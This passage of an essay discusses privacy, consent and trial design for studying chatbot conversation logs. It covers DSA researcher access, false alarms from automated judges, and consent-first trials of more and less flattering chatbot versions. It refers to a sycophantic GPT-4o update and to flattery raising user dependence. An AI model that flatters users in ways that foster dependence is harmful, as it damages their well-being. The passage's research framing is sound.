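Privacy is a good reason not to give every researcher access to everything. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and removing their names may not hide who they are. If the only midwife on a small island describes her week, anyone who knows the island can identify her. She may also describe her patients, who haven't agreed to share their information. Data donation has the same problem, because a donor who writes about her husband can't consent on his behalf.

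Research access has led to abuse before. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Tech Policy Press raises a similar worry about the DSA, since vetted researchers may take personal data outside the EU. Wide access could also damage the research. If users thought strangers might read their chats, those with the most to lose would opt out or stop confiding, and the logs would no longer include the people researchers most want to study.

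These objections apply much more to some kinds of data than to others. Few people would object to a published rate of flattery by topic and month. When researchers need individual records, the DSA allows for secure environments where they can analyse the data but can't take it away. Someone will still have to read a few conversations, because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 10 false alarms, outnumbering the three real cases in the earlier example. A small team could read all 13 in a secure environment, which would expose far fewer people than releasing the whole sample.

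Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. This is partly why they ran a separate trial with recruited volunteers instead of experimenting on ordinary ChatGPT users.

That rule is sensible for research, but it fits poorly with how companies test their products, as in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If consent is necessary only when someone measures well-being, a company can give people a more flattering chatbot without asking to see whether they use it more, but needs their consent to see whether it makes them lonelier. An optional survey at the end of an ordinary A/B test would help a little, but if users of the more flattering version were more willing to answer, the two groups' replies would not be comparable.

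A better design would ask for consent first and assign versions afterwards. Volunteers would know that they might get one of several versions, but not which. They would differ from other users, so the result might not hold for everyone, but the groups would still be comparable. Enough people would probably volunteer. If one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users signed up, 180,000 people would start and about 70,000 would finish at the OpenAI–MIT trial's completion rate, which is more than the 47,000 needed to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000.

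Consent also matters in a trial of that size. If the more flattering version doubled the rate of dependence, about 24 more of the 23,500 people assigned to it would become badly dependent. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the current chatbot with a less flattering one, so that nobody gets more flattery than they already do. They would still have to watch both groups, because a prompt that reduces flattery can also make a chatbot colder.
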